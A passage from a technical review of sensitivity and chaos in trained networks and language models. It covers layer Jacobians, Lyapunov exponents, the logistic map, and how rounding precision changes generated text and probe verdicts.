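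Both findings can be true because "alignment" means something different in each. Aubry and colleagues tested whether two layers have the same sensitive input directions and the same output directions. Amplification compounds only if one layer's *output* directions match the next layer's *input* directions. Coupling between layers is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Ten identical copies of A have perfect coupling, but κ for the ten is only 0.16. If the input and output directions also coincided, as Aubry and colleagues assume in one derivation, a direction with singular value s in each block would grow by a factor of 1 + s per layer, or (1 + s)^L over L layers.

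### Rotation, non-normality and the bottleneck

Fernando and Guitchounts also computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. They did this at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, without the approximations used in earlier work.

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. Each pair means the matrix rotates vectors within some plane as well as stretching or shrinking them. The authors treat this as a sign that the models process information through rotation, but the figure alone is weak evidence. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

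The results on non-normality are more informative. The authors measured it with the Henrici departure,

√(‖J‖_F² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖J‖_F,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and close to 1 when the eigenvalues account for very little of the matrix's size. For A it is 0.99. In Llama it fell from 0.91 in early layers to 0.47 in late ones. They call the early layers near-pure rotators, but a pure rotation is a normal matrix and amplifies nothing. These layers are better described as reading from one set of directions and writing to another, as A does.

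The Jacobians of the late layers look closer to normal mainly because of the identity path. With the identity subtracted, the blocks' Jacobians remained strongly non-normal at every depth, but their Frobenius norm fell from 96% of the full layer's to 52%.

Llama's full Jacobian product has an effective rank of only 6.7, while its last layer alone has an effective rank of 436, so the bottleneck builds up over many layers. The effective rank of the full product was 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards. The real fall was probably larger, because the calculation kept only the top 512 directions, which capped the figure for the untrained model.

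One test of whether non-normality causes this bottleneck rewrites each layer's Jacobian in axes where it becomes a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues plus a part above the diagonal. In A, the part above the diagonal is the entry 10. Deleting this part from every layer of Llama while keeping the eigenvalues raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Restoring it also increased the size of the product by several orders of magnitude, as transient growth would. Replacing it with random matrices of the same magnitude gave an effective rank of 216, so the effect depends on the structure that training produced and not just on its magnitude.

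Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token, without the tokens before it, which limits how far their results apply to a model reading ordinary text. A lone token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so their Jacobians leave out the influence of earlier tokens and the effect of shifting attention between tokens. Farid's 16-token measurements include both effects.

The eigenvalues and the deletion test also come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging can hide the structure of individual Jacobians even when nothing cancels. If the Jacobian is diag(100, 1) for half the inputs and diag(1, 100) for the other half, the average is diag(50.5, 50.5). Each input has one sensitive direction with a gain of 100, but the average has about half that gain in every direction.

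### Two models of the same depth

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured layer gains in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, which both have 24 layers. The figures are worst-case gains of each block's own output, without the identity path, averaged over ten prompts. The ranges show the lowest and highest values across those prompts.

| Layer | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 (14.9–20.2) | 15.0 (12.5–18.6) |
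| 1 | 1.8 (1.7–2.1) | 1.7 (1.4–2.0) |
| 5 | 1.5 (1.2–1.7) | 5.1 (3.7–5.7) |
| 12 | 1.0 (0.9–1.1) | 1.1 (1.0–1.3) |
| 20 | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 4.5 (3.4–9.5) |
| 23 | 2.2 (1.9–2.4) | 12.3 (10.0–17.4) |

The two models have similar gains at the start and in the middle of the network. After that, GPT-2's gains keep falling until just before the end, while Pythia's climb to 12.3. The models differ in training data and in how they encode word order, among other things, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause. Part of GPT-2's decline may come from normalization, whose absolute gain falls as the residual vector gets longer.

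Garcia calls layers with a norm below 1 contractive, but the term applies only to the block. The full layer also includes the identity path, so a block with a norm of 0.75 can still give the layer a gain of up to 1.75. The norms may also be too low. Garcia estimated them by power iteration with finite differences, which supply Jv but not the transpose product. Repeatedly applying J alone finds the largest eigenvalue instead of the largest singular value, and for A it would settle at 0.9 instead of 10.08. If Garcia's calculation worked that way, strongly non-normal layers could have much larger gains than the table shows.

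### Setting a threshold

In an ordinary trained transformer, many layers have a worst-case gain above 1, and gains near 10 are not unusual. The gain tends to be high in the first layer and lower in the middle layers, while in the late layers it varies from model to model. The gain of the whole network is far below the product of the layers' gains and is concentrated in a few directions. *Chaos in reason* attributes the expansion to attention and the feedforward network, and the damping to normalization and the residual connection.

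The alarm threshold for gain has to be set separately for each layer of each model. On Garcia's averages, a monitor that flagged any layer with a gain above 5 would flag seven of the 24 layers in Pythia-410M, a model with no known fault. In GPT-2 Medium, it would flag only the first layer, and it would miss a sixfold rise at layer 20 from the normal value of 0.75 to 4.5.

A monitor's limit also has to suit the input. Rothauge and colleagues found that the singular values of their image classifiers barely changed from one image to another, so a few images might be enough to calibrate a monitor for those models. Language models vary more across inputs. At layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the highest gain among Garcia's ten prompts was nearly three times the lowest. Ten prompts are too few to show which kinds of text produce high gains, but a limit calibrated on encyclopedia articles could easily raise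 false alarms on computer code or miss real changes in gain on it.

A workable baseline would therefore record the range of gains at each layer over many ordinary inputs of each type, using individual Jacobians rather than their average. The baseline and the monitor would have to use the same number of tokens and treat the identity path the same way. The baseline would also need to include the gain of the whole network, because the layers Farid measured became about five times as sensitive in relative terms without a matching rise in the total gain. The layer gains were still rising at Pythia's last checkpoint, so further training would make the baseline outdated.

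## Telling chaos from ordinary sensitivity

Chaos is a property of repeated steps, so one large Jacobian doesn't show that a system is chaotic. A system is *chaotic* if it follows fixed rules with no randomness, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and makes tiny differences grow exponentially on average. A trained model can behave this way only if its output is fed back as input. Examples include a weather model that steps a forecast forward, a control policy whose actions change its next observations, and a language model that takes its own generated tokens as input.

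### The Lyapunov exponent

The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Suppose a map takes the state x₀ to x₁, x₁ to x₂ and so on, and let J_k be the Jacobian of the k-th step. For an initial nudge d of length 1,

λ = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) ln ‖J_n ⋯ J_2 J_1 d‖.

If λ is 0.1, the nudge grows by about 10.5% per step on average. If λ is negative, the nudge dies out. Almost every initial direction gives the same λ, the system's largest exponent, because the fastest-growing part of the nudge eventually dwarfs the rest. Stopping after a fixed number of steps gives a *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*.

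Multiplying the Jacobians without rescaling soon fails on a computer. At a gain of 2 per step, the nudge exceeds the largest double-precision number after 1,024 steps. The standard method therefore starts with a vector of length 1 and, at each step, applies the Jacobian, records the logarithm of the new length, rescales the vector to length 1, and moves the state forward. The average of the recorded logarithms is the exponent. Because the Jacobian is linear, rescaling the vector doesn't change the factor by which it grows at each step. To find several exponents, the method carries several vectors and makes them perpendicular again after every step, as in block power iteration.

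*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that imitates the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of atmospheric convection. The calculation discarded the first 2,000 steps, to let the system reach its long-run behaviour, and then followed the vector for 3,000 more. The transformer's exponent had the same sign as the true equations' exponent at all ten parameter settings, and the two differed by at most a few tenths.

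Another method needs no derivatives. It starts two copies of the system a tiny distance apart, records how much the distance grows in one step, moves the second copy back to the original distance from the first, and repeats.

### The logistic map

The logistic map shows both kinds of behaviour with a single number as its state:

x → r x(1 − x),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a fixed parameter. Its Jacobian is just the slope, r(1 − 2x).

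At r = 4 the map is chaotic. Writing x as sin²θ turns 4x(1 − x) into sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any small error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. An error of 10⁻⁶ grows by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, in 20 steps, and is then about as large as the whole range. Starting with an error a million times smaller, 10⁻¹², delays this by only 20 steps.

In the logistic map at r = 3.2, almost every starting point ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799. The slopes at these two points are −0.083 and −1.917, and their product is 0.16. The Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of 0.16, or about −0.92. An error shrinks to 40% of its size per step on average, so 20 steps reduce an error of 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁴. Every second step nearly doubles the error, so someone who measured the slope only at 0.799 would wrongly conclude that the system is unstable.

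A much larger gain can be equally harmless. The function tanh(1000x) is very sensitive at x = 0, where its gain is 1,000. Inputs of −0.001 and 0.001 give outputs of −0.76 and 0.76. If each output becomes the next input, the two runs reach −1 and 1 almost at once and stay there, where the gain is practically zero. Any two runs that start on the same side of zero converge to the same value, so the function is not chaotic. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic, even though its gain never exceeds 4.

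### A test for chaos

A claim that a trained model is chaotic should meet five conditions:

1. The map is iterated, with each output serving as the next input.
2. Trajectories stay bounded and do not settle into a fixed point or a cycle.
3. Small differences grow exponentially over a real range of sizes, such as from a millionth of the system's range to a tenth.
4. The growth rate stays the same for a starting difference ten or a hundred times smaller.
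5. Rounding is not the cause, so the growth persists in more precise arithmetic.

A positive Lyapunov exponent alone does not establish chaos. The map x → 2x has an exponent of ln 2, but its nonzero trajectories grow without bound. The logistic map at r = 4 has a fixed point at 0.75, where the slope is −2. A trajectory that starts exactly there also has an exponent of ln 2, but it stays at that point.

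Finite-time exponents need even more care because transient growth can make them positive in a stable system. The non-normal matrix A from the previous section, with both eigenvalues at 0.9, has a worst-case gain of about 39 over ten steps. Its ten-step exponent is therefore 0.37, although its true exponent is ln 0.9, or −0.11.

A real Lyapunov exponent doesn't depend on the size of the starting difference, so changing that size exposes many false positives. If rounding adds noise larger than the difference between two copies, the noise determines their distance after one step, regardless of the map. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows that the estimated exponent then rises by about 2.3 for every tenfold cut in the starting difference.

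### A language-model loop that passes

Jones studied a loop that meets these conditions, using released language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector. At each step, the loop replaces that vector with the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, a continuous substitute for choosing a token. The prompt and position stay fixed, so the state is always a single vector, with 896 numbers in the smallest model. The state stays bounded because a weighted average of embeddings always lies within their convex hull.

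The loop's behaviour depended on the temperature and on the strength of a fixed vector that Jones added to the residual stream. The temperature divides the scores before softmax, so a higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens. In the smallest model, some combinations of these settings made the loop repeat a short text forever, while others made it chaotic. In the map that Jones studied most closely, 30% of the combinations had a positive exponent and no detected cycle over 300 steps. Temperature alone produced chaos in most of the other models too.

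At 448 settings, the exponents Jones estimated from pairs of nearby runs agreed to within 0.0041 with those from exact derivatives. However, a run of 300 steps can suggest chaos but can't confirm it. Of the 192 settings labelled chaotic in the main map, 143 were still wandering after 100,000 steps, but the other 49 had fallen into cycles, some only after tens of thousands of steps.

The route to chaos also matched that of the logistic map. As r rises from 3.2, the logistic map's cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and the gaps between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692. Jones followed such a cascade through nine doublings in the smallest model, and the last ratio between successive gaps was 4.6688, which rounding noise would not produce.

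The same experiments show why single-step gains cannot identify chaos. On one grid of settings, the typical worst-case gain of one step was about 20 where the loop was chaotic and 13 where it settled into a cycle. Actual differences in the chaotic runs grew by a factor of only about 1.35 per step. The average worst-case gain of single steps gave the right sign of the exponent in 13 of 24 sampled settings, while multiplying the Jacobians over about 20 consecutive steps before measuring the gain gave the right sign in 23.

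Jones also looked for a link between chaos and wrong answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its loop chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones accounted for the difficulty of each problem, which suggests that harder problems caused both the chaos and the errors.

### Order and chaos in random networks

Deep learning researchers began using the word "chaos" when studying a different kind of repetition, the passage of a signal through many layers. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied whether two similar inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the layers of very wide, untrained networks with random weights.

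The answer depends on one number, χ₁, the average factor by which a layer multiplies the *squared* length of a small random nudge:

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q* is the mean squared input to a neuron once signals have settled to a steady size, and the average is over a standard normal variable z. Larger weights raise χ₁, while an activation function that flattens at large inputs lowers it. Each layer multiplies the size of the nudge by √χ₁, so ½ ln χ₁ is the analogue of a Lyapunov exponent.

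If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered* phase, and the representations of any two inputs become more alike with depth until they are nearly indistinguishable. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic* phase, and the representations of even nearly identical inputs drift apart until their similarity reaches a fixed lower level. Both are failures for a deep network, because its output either barely depends on the input or magnifies trivial differences.

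Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out what this means for training. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a typical depth of −1/ln χ₁ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9, 99.5 for χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at χ₁ = 1. The mean square of the gradients also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer as they pass backwards through the network. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original value, while any χ₁ above 1 makes it grow exponentially with depth. They trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked only when the network was not much deeper than the distance a signal could travel through it. Very deep networks of this type therefore need starting weights close to the boundary, known as the edge of chaos.

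This theory explains how to start training, but it does not show that a trained network is chaotic. The signal passes once through each layer, and each layer has its own weights. Poole and colleagues call the effect "transient chaos" because the process stops at the last layer. Training also replaces the random weights with ones that depend on the data, and identity paths like those in transformers make the transition between order and chaos more gradual.

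### Ridges between classes

In a trained classifier, high sensitivity is concentrated where the correct answer changes. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. For each input they computed

λ_L = (1/L) ln σ₁(J),

where L is the number of hidden layers and J is the Jacobian from the input to the last of them. In deep, narrow networks, large positive values formed a ridge along the circle. At each point on the ridge, the direction of greatest stretching ran across it, from one class to the other.

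The task requires this ridge of high gain. If the nearest points of opposite classes are 0.01 apart and their targets are −1 and 1, the output has to change by 2 over a distance of 0.01, so the network needs a gain of about 200 between them.

Ordinary sensitivity and chaos differ in how the total gain changes with depth. Storm and colleagues found that the total gain on the ridge levelled off as they added layers, because training stops increasing it once the classes are far enough apart. If the total gain stays at 200, the finite-time exponent is 0.66 for 8 layers and 0.33 for 16, and it keeps falling towards zero as the network gets deeper. In a chaotic map, the exponent would settle at a positive value, so doubling the number of steps would square the gain, from 200 to 40,000.

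The pattern also appeared on handwritten digits, in a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and an accuracy of 98.88%. Exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for images between digits. Inputs with larger exponents had higher error rates, and their classifications varied more across networks trained from different starting weights. When an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell again on the other side. A high exponent here is useful for identifying inputs whose classification is uncertain, but that is a different fault from instability.

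A map of exponents can lack ridges even when a boundary between classes is nearby. As Storm and colleagues made their networks wider, the ridges faded until the exponent was nearly the same for every input, although the networks still separated the classes. A very wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that its last layer can separate them without any extra stretching near the boundary.

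### Two nearly identical runs of a language model

*Chaos in reason*, by the physicists Gregorio Jaca, János Török and Kristóf Benedek, makes the most detailed case for chaos in ordinary text generation. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. The model always chose its top-scoring token, so two runs from exactly the same start should produce the same text. They repeated the measurements inside the network, but not those on generated text, with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

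They added a small random vector to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting run with others. The vector's length was between 0.00025 and 0.0005, usually 0.00035 or 0.0004. A much larger vector would have changed the first word of the answer. Rounding would have erased a much smaller one, because the 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart.

The Jacobians showed that both the feedforward networks and attention can amplify small perturbations. The feedforward networks had a worst-case gain above 1 at every layer, and their root-mean-square gain in random directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both gains rose towards the end of the network. Attention, measured over all tokens at once, also had a worst-case gain above 1 at every layer. Normalization counteracted this amplification.

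Simple effects can account for some of this stretching and contracting. The gain of attention grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, which copying alone can produce. If N tokens all read from the first one, a small change to the first token appears in all N, and the combined length of N equal copies is √N times that of one. The contraction by normalization is partly a change of scale, which relative gain excludes.

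Jaca and colleagues then followed nudges through whole layers. The nudges grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle, their size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A power of 1 means that doubling the nudge doubles the response, so the result confirms that the first-order formula works at these sizes. A stable network would give the same power, so this figure is not a Lyapunov exponent, though it is easily mistaken for one.

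In generated text, by contrast, the two runs at first chose exactly the same tokens in about 90% of the pairs. Their hidden states still differed slightly, but the difference often shrank, which gave a negative finite-time exponent. Then one run chose a different token, and the two quickly moved apart until their distance stopped growing. The other 10% followed less regular patterns. The separation looked smoother when whole sentences were compared instead of hidden states, because this comparison averages over many tokens.

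A further experiment limited how far back each token could attend. With a span of one token, the perturbation could not spread and the runs never separated. With very short spans, they separated almost immediately. With medium spans, they again never separated, because the perturbed prompt fell outside the span after the model had written enough identical tokens. With long spans, they separated after a delay. Attention to the prompt therefore sustains the perturbation.

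The paper adds two pieces of indirect evidence. Plots of when a run returned close to an earlier state showed many short stretches of similarity in the deeper layers, as they do for the Lorenz system. The last layer's states also seemed to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. Both results suggest structured, non-repeating motion, but neither shows that small differences grow exponentially.

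### Does this count as chaos?

Jaca and colleagues argue that language models are chaotic, or nearly so, and describe them as operating "near the edge of chaos". The hidden states stay bounded, the text does not simply repeat, and a change far too small to matter to a reader can lead to a different answer. They acknowledge that the original and changed runs separate in jumps, and that an exponential curve generally fits this separation poorly, but they expect such jumps from a chaotic system with discrete output.

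A single pass through a model's layers does not by itself qualify as chaos. Farid notes that language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so a long-run Lyapunov exponent over depth has no meaning and only finite-time versions can be computed. Generation does repeat the same map many times, but its state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and never returns to an earlier value. This limits how much of the standard theory applies.

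Discreteness is a weaker objection to calling a language model chaotic than it first appears. A model with a fixed vocabulary and context length has a finite number of possible states, so a run without randomness must eventually repeat itself, which a chaotic run never does. But the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, must also repeat itself on any computer, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. The number of possible texts is also so large that the repetition might never matter in practice.

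The more serious problem is that the small difference does not seem to compound from token to token. While both runs choose the same tokens, they feed back identical embeddings, so the difference does not pass from output to input. It survives only in stored activations from earlier positions, and attention passes information from these only to higher layers. Every path from the perturbed prompt to a later score therefore crosses at most 28 layers, however many tokens the model has written. If each layer can multiply the largest change it receives by at most some fixed factor, the total gain has a ceiling that does not rise with the length of the text. The average growth rate per token then falls to zero or below as the text gets longer. This fits the shrinking distances that Jaca and colleagues saw before the first different token.

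Near-ties between the top two token scores could explain the sudden jump without any exponential growth. The gap between these scores varies from token to token. A perturbation that shifts the gap by 0.001 has no effect on the text until the gap is smaller than 0.001, and then it can change which token the model picks.

The two explanations predict different waiting times before two runs separate. In a chaotic system, making the perturbation ten times smaller delays separation by a fixed number of steps, about 3.3 for the logistic map at r = 4. If near-ties are the cause, and small gaps of every size are about equally common, the same reduction makes the average wait ten times longer. Jaca and colleagues measured the right quantity for this comparison, the number of tokens the runs shared before they first differed. But their main perturbations differed in size by at most a factor of two,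 and the waiting times varied widely. Repeating the experiment at higher numerical precision, with perturbations from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹⁰, would be a much better test.

The text is also a poor guide to what is happening inside the model. Jones found that the continuous loop was chaotic at 182 settings along one line, but at 65 of those the top-scoring token repeated in a fixed cycle for all 2,000 measured steps. The probabilities kept changing chaotically, but never enough to break that cycle.

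Farid states that the exponent of generation "has not been measured for language models" and lists it as an open problem. A table in the same paper marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two statements are compatible because observing that runs diverge does not establish how fast they do. The finite-time exponents in *Chaos in reason* change from negative to positive within a single pair of runs, and the paper concludes that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate. Jones measured exponents reliably, but for a loop that feeds back averages instead of chosen tokens, and describes ordinary generation as a different system.

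On this evidence, Farid is right that the exponent is still unmeasured. Farid suggests computing the full set of exponents for models the size of GPT-2 by carrying many vectors through the Jacobians. That would work for the layers and for continuous loops, but two texts separate when a token changes, and derivatives miss that change. Measuring the difference in tokens would capture it, but the smallest possible difference is one token. In the runs that Jaca and colleagues compared, the distance stopped growing soon after the first token differed, which leaves very little range over which to fit an exponential.

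## Rounding error and the limits of the derivative

A Jacobian accurately predicts a model's response only over a limited range of perturbation sizes. It describes how an ideal function responds to an infinitesimal change, but a deployed model computes with rounded numbers, so a tiny change to its input can vanish or get lost in rounding noise. A large enough change goes beyond the region where the Jacobian's linear approximation is accurate.

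### Tiny nudges in single precision

*Numerical Instability and Chaos*, by Chashi Mahiul Islam and colleagues at Florida State University, studies very small perturbations. They moved an embedding a distance ε in a chosen direction, measured how far the model's final hidden state moved, and divided that distance by ε. The final hidden state is the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into scores. Most of the work used Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 32-bit precision.

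The response fell into three regimes. In the *constant* regime, where nudges were below a certain size, the output stayed the same in every bit. In the *chaotic* regime, just above that size, the gains were enormous and hardly depended on direction. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, singular directions with very different singular values, single coordinates and a random direction all gave similar results. In the *signal-dominated* regime, with larger nudges such as 0.1, the gains followed the order of the singular values, as the Jacobian predicts. The same pattern appeared in 16-bit bfloat16 at larger nudges and in 64-bit arithmetic at smaller ones.

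For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian's singular values ranged from 615.3 down to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Along each of the 4,096 singular directions, Islam and colleagues searched for the largest nudge that left every bit of the final hidden state unchanged. This limit averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹, with occasional spikes up to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. By this measure, a direction with a gain of 615 was no more fragile than one with a gain of almost zero.

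They also increased ε in tiny steps and divided the change in the output at each step by the step size. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They ran Llama on 100 prompts from each set and GPT-OSS on 10.

| Model | Prompts | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest drift | Mean gap between top two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
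| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.54 |

Most steps changed nothing, so the median was 0, but rare jumps raised the mean to the hundreds of thousands for GPT-OSS and the millions for Llama. Islam and colleagues conclude that language models "operate at the boundary of numerical chaos".

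### What the large slopes measure

Rounding can account for these results without chaos. Single-precision numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart. A nudge of length 10⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, shifts each one by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². A coordinate of 0.01 therefore rounds back to its old value, and only coordinates below about 0.00003 can change. This means the limit depends on the embedding's smallest coordinates rather than the singular value, which would explain why it is nearly the same in every direction.

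Changing a single input bit may make numbers throughout the network round differently, and the output then moves by the accumulated rounding error. Suppose that error is 10⁻⁴, in line with most of the drifts in the table. Dividing it by a nudge of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a slope of a million. The slope is this large because the nudge is so small, and a nudge half the size would give two million.

Rounding alone need not make the mean slope large. With equal steps, the mean slope is the total distance the output travels divided by the range of ε. If a computer rounds x to the nearest thousandth and x increases in steps of a millionth, the slope is 0 for 999 steps out of 1,000 and 1,000 for the remaining step, so the mean is 1, the correct gain. Means in the millions, beside a largest singular value of 615, indicate that the output mostly jumped back and forth instead of moving steadily away. One jump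 of 10⁻⁴ for every 10⁻¹⁰ increase in ε is enough to produce a mean of a million.

The jumps did not come close to changing the model's choice of token. In three of the four rows of the table, the smallest gap between the top two scores equals the mean gap to four decimal places, so the gap hardly changed. In the fourth row, the smallest gap is 0.50.

To see the predicted token change, Islam and colleagues shifted an embedding until the top two scores were almost equal, then applied a grid of nudges of up to 10⁻⁸ along pairs of singular directions. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, and the regions where each token won broke into roughly 800 separate patches. Even with a gain of 615, a nudge of 10⁻⁸ moves the final hidden state by only 6 × 10⁻⁶, far less than the rounding error of 10⁻⁴, so rounding error determined which token won. Islam and colleagues call this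 geometry fractal, but on a grid of much larger nudges the true response would outweigh the rounding error, and the boundary should look like an ordinary curve.

The paper's proposed remedy also supports the rounding explanation. A single measurement along the top singular direction gave a gain above 900, which is impossible for a map whose largest singular value is 615.3. Islam and colleagues then added random nudges of about 10⁻⁹ to both the original and the perturbed input, and averaged the outputs over many runs. The estimate fell to about 600 with ten runs and stayed there from 100 runs to 4,000. The Jacobian's prediction was therefore correct, and rounding noise had distorted the single measurement. A larger step should fix the problem with less computation. With rounding error of 10⁻⁴ and a gain of 615, a single step of 10⁻⁴ has an error of about 0.2%, provided the function is close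 to linear over that distance.

Islam and colleagues attribute the instability to an "avalanche" in the early layers, where small errors either grow rapidly or vanish. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how ordinary rounding differences travel through three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The differences grew by a factor of only 1.01 per block relative to the length of the activation vector, and deeper blocks were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third. This rules out sustained exponential growth after the third block in those models, but not a fast rise before it. Such a rise would occur if a tiny perturbation set off rounding differences that soon reached their normal size.

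Some claims in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* are not supported by its own results. It says stability limits in one plane vary over four orders of magnitude, but they run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of four. It gives the spread of the singular values as five orders of magnitude in one place and six in another, but the values it reports, 615 and 3 × 10⁻⁹, are eleven orders apart. It also presents numerical error as the cause of failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating models, although none of its experiments used such a system.

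### How rounding changes generated text

Rounding differences change what language models write, even when the model always picks the top-scoring token. These differences arise because the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

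The order of addition depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size varies with the load on the server. *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines as naming this variation as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. Chugh, a blogger, reports that the company sent a thousand identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different completions. All thousand responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

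Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the output text differed between combinations for more than 90% of the problems in the MATH500 mathematics benchmark in bfloat16, against 2.2% in single precision. In one case, the model assigned the next word a probability of 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another.

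Their most quoted figures, the abstract's "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and difference of 9,000 tokens in length, are both standard deviations across the 12 settings. The accuracy figure comes from AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, so each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

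Rounding changes which token is chosen when it raises another token's score, relative to the leading token's, by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested this by comparing bfloat16 with float16, a 16-bit format that has finer spacing but a smaller range. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the typical rounding difference in a score was 0.026. The two formats gave different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two scores were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point where the texts first differed. Exact ties are common because bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The rounding error that had built up in earlier layers was about the same whether or not the texts diverged, so the gap predicted divergence much better than the error did.

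Comparing formats also helps to distinguish near-ties from chaos. Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller. If near-ties are the cause, flips should be about eight times rarer at each token, whereas chaos would only delay the divergence of the runs. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size caused 25% of paired runs to diverge by the 20th token in bfloat16, and 3.6% in float16. Assuming a constant chance of divergence at each token, these figures correspond to 1.4% and 0.18% per token, a ratio of 7.8.

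Single precision is about 65,000 times finer than bfloat16, so the near-tie explanation predicts practically no divergence among the 16,830 pairs Khatri compared in single precision, and there was none. The first token differed in 2.1% of pairs in bfloat16 and 0.4% in float16, a ratio of about 5, whereas the explanation predicts about 8. One of the three models contributed only to the bfloat16 figure because its activations were too large for float16, and the runs were only twenty tokens long. Despite these limitations, the near-tie explanation fits the results well.

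Different text is not necessarily worse. In Du and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the two formats produced the same token sequence for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail result for 97.6%. Similar overall scores can also hide many changes in individual answers. On mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, but 19% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

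The same applies to safety monitors. Khatri studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and that some developers use to detect misuse. Rounding changed the probes' verdicts mainly by changing the generated text. When both runs processed the same prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% changed where the texts had diverged and 0.15% where they had not.

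Developers can remove most of this variation with some loss of efficiency. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full single precision. Another approach fixes the order of addition regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this makes output fully repeatable but slows the software by about 34%. Fixing the order does not widen the gap between the top two scores, so when they are nearly tied, a small change to the prompt can still change which is higher.

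### Plateaus inside the model

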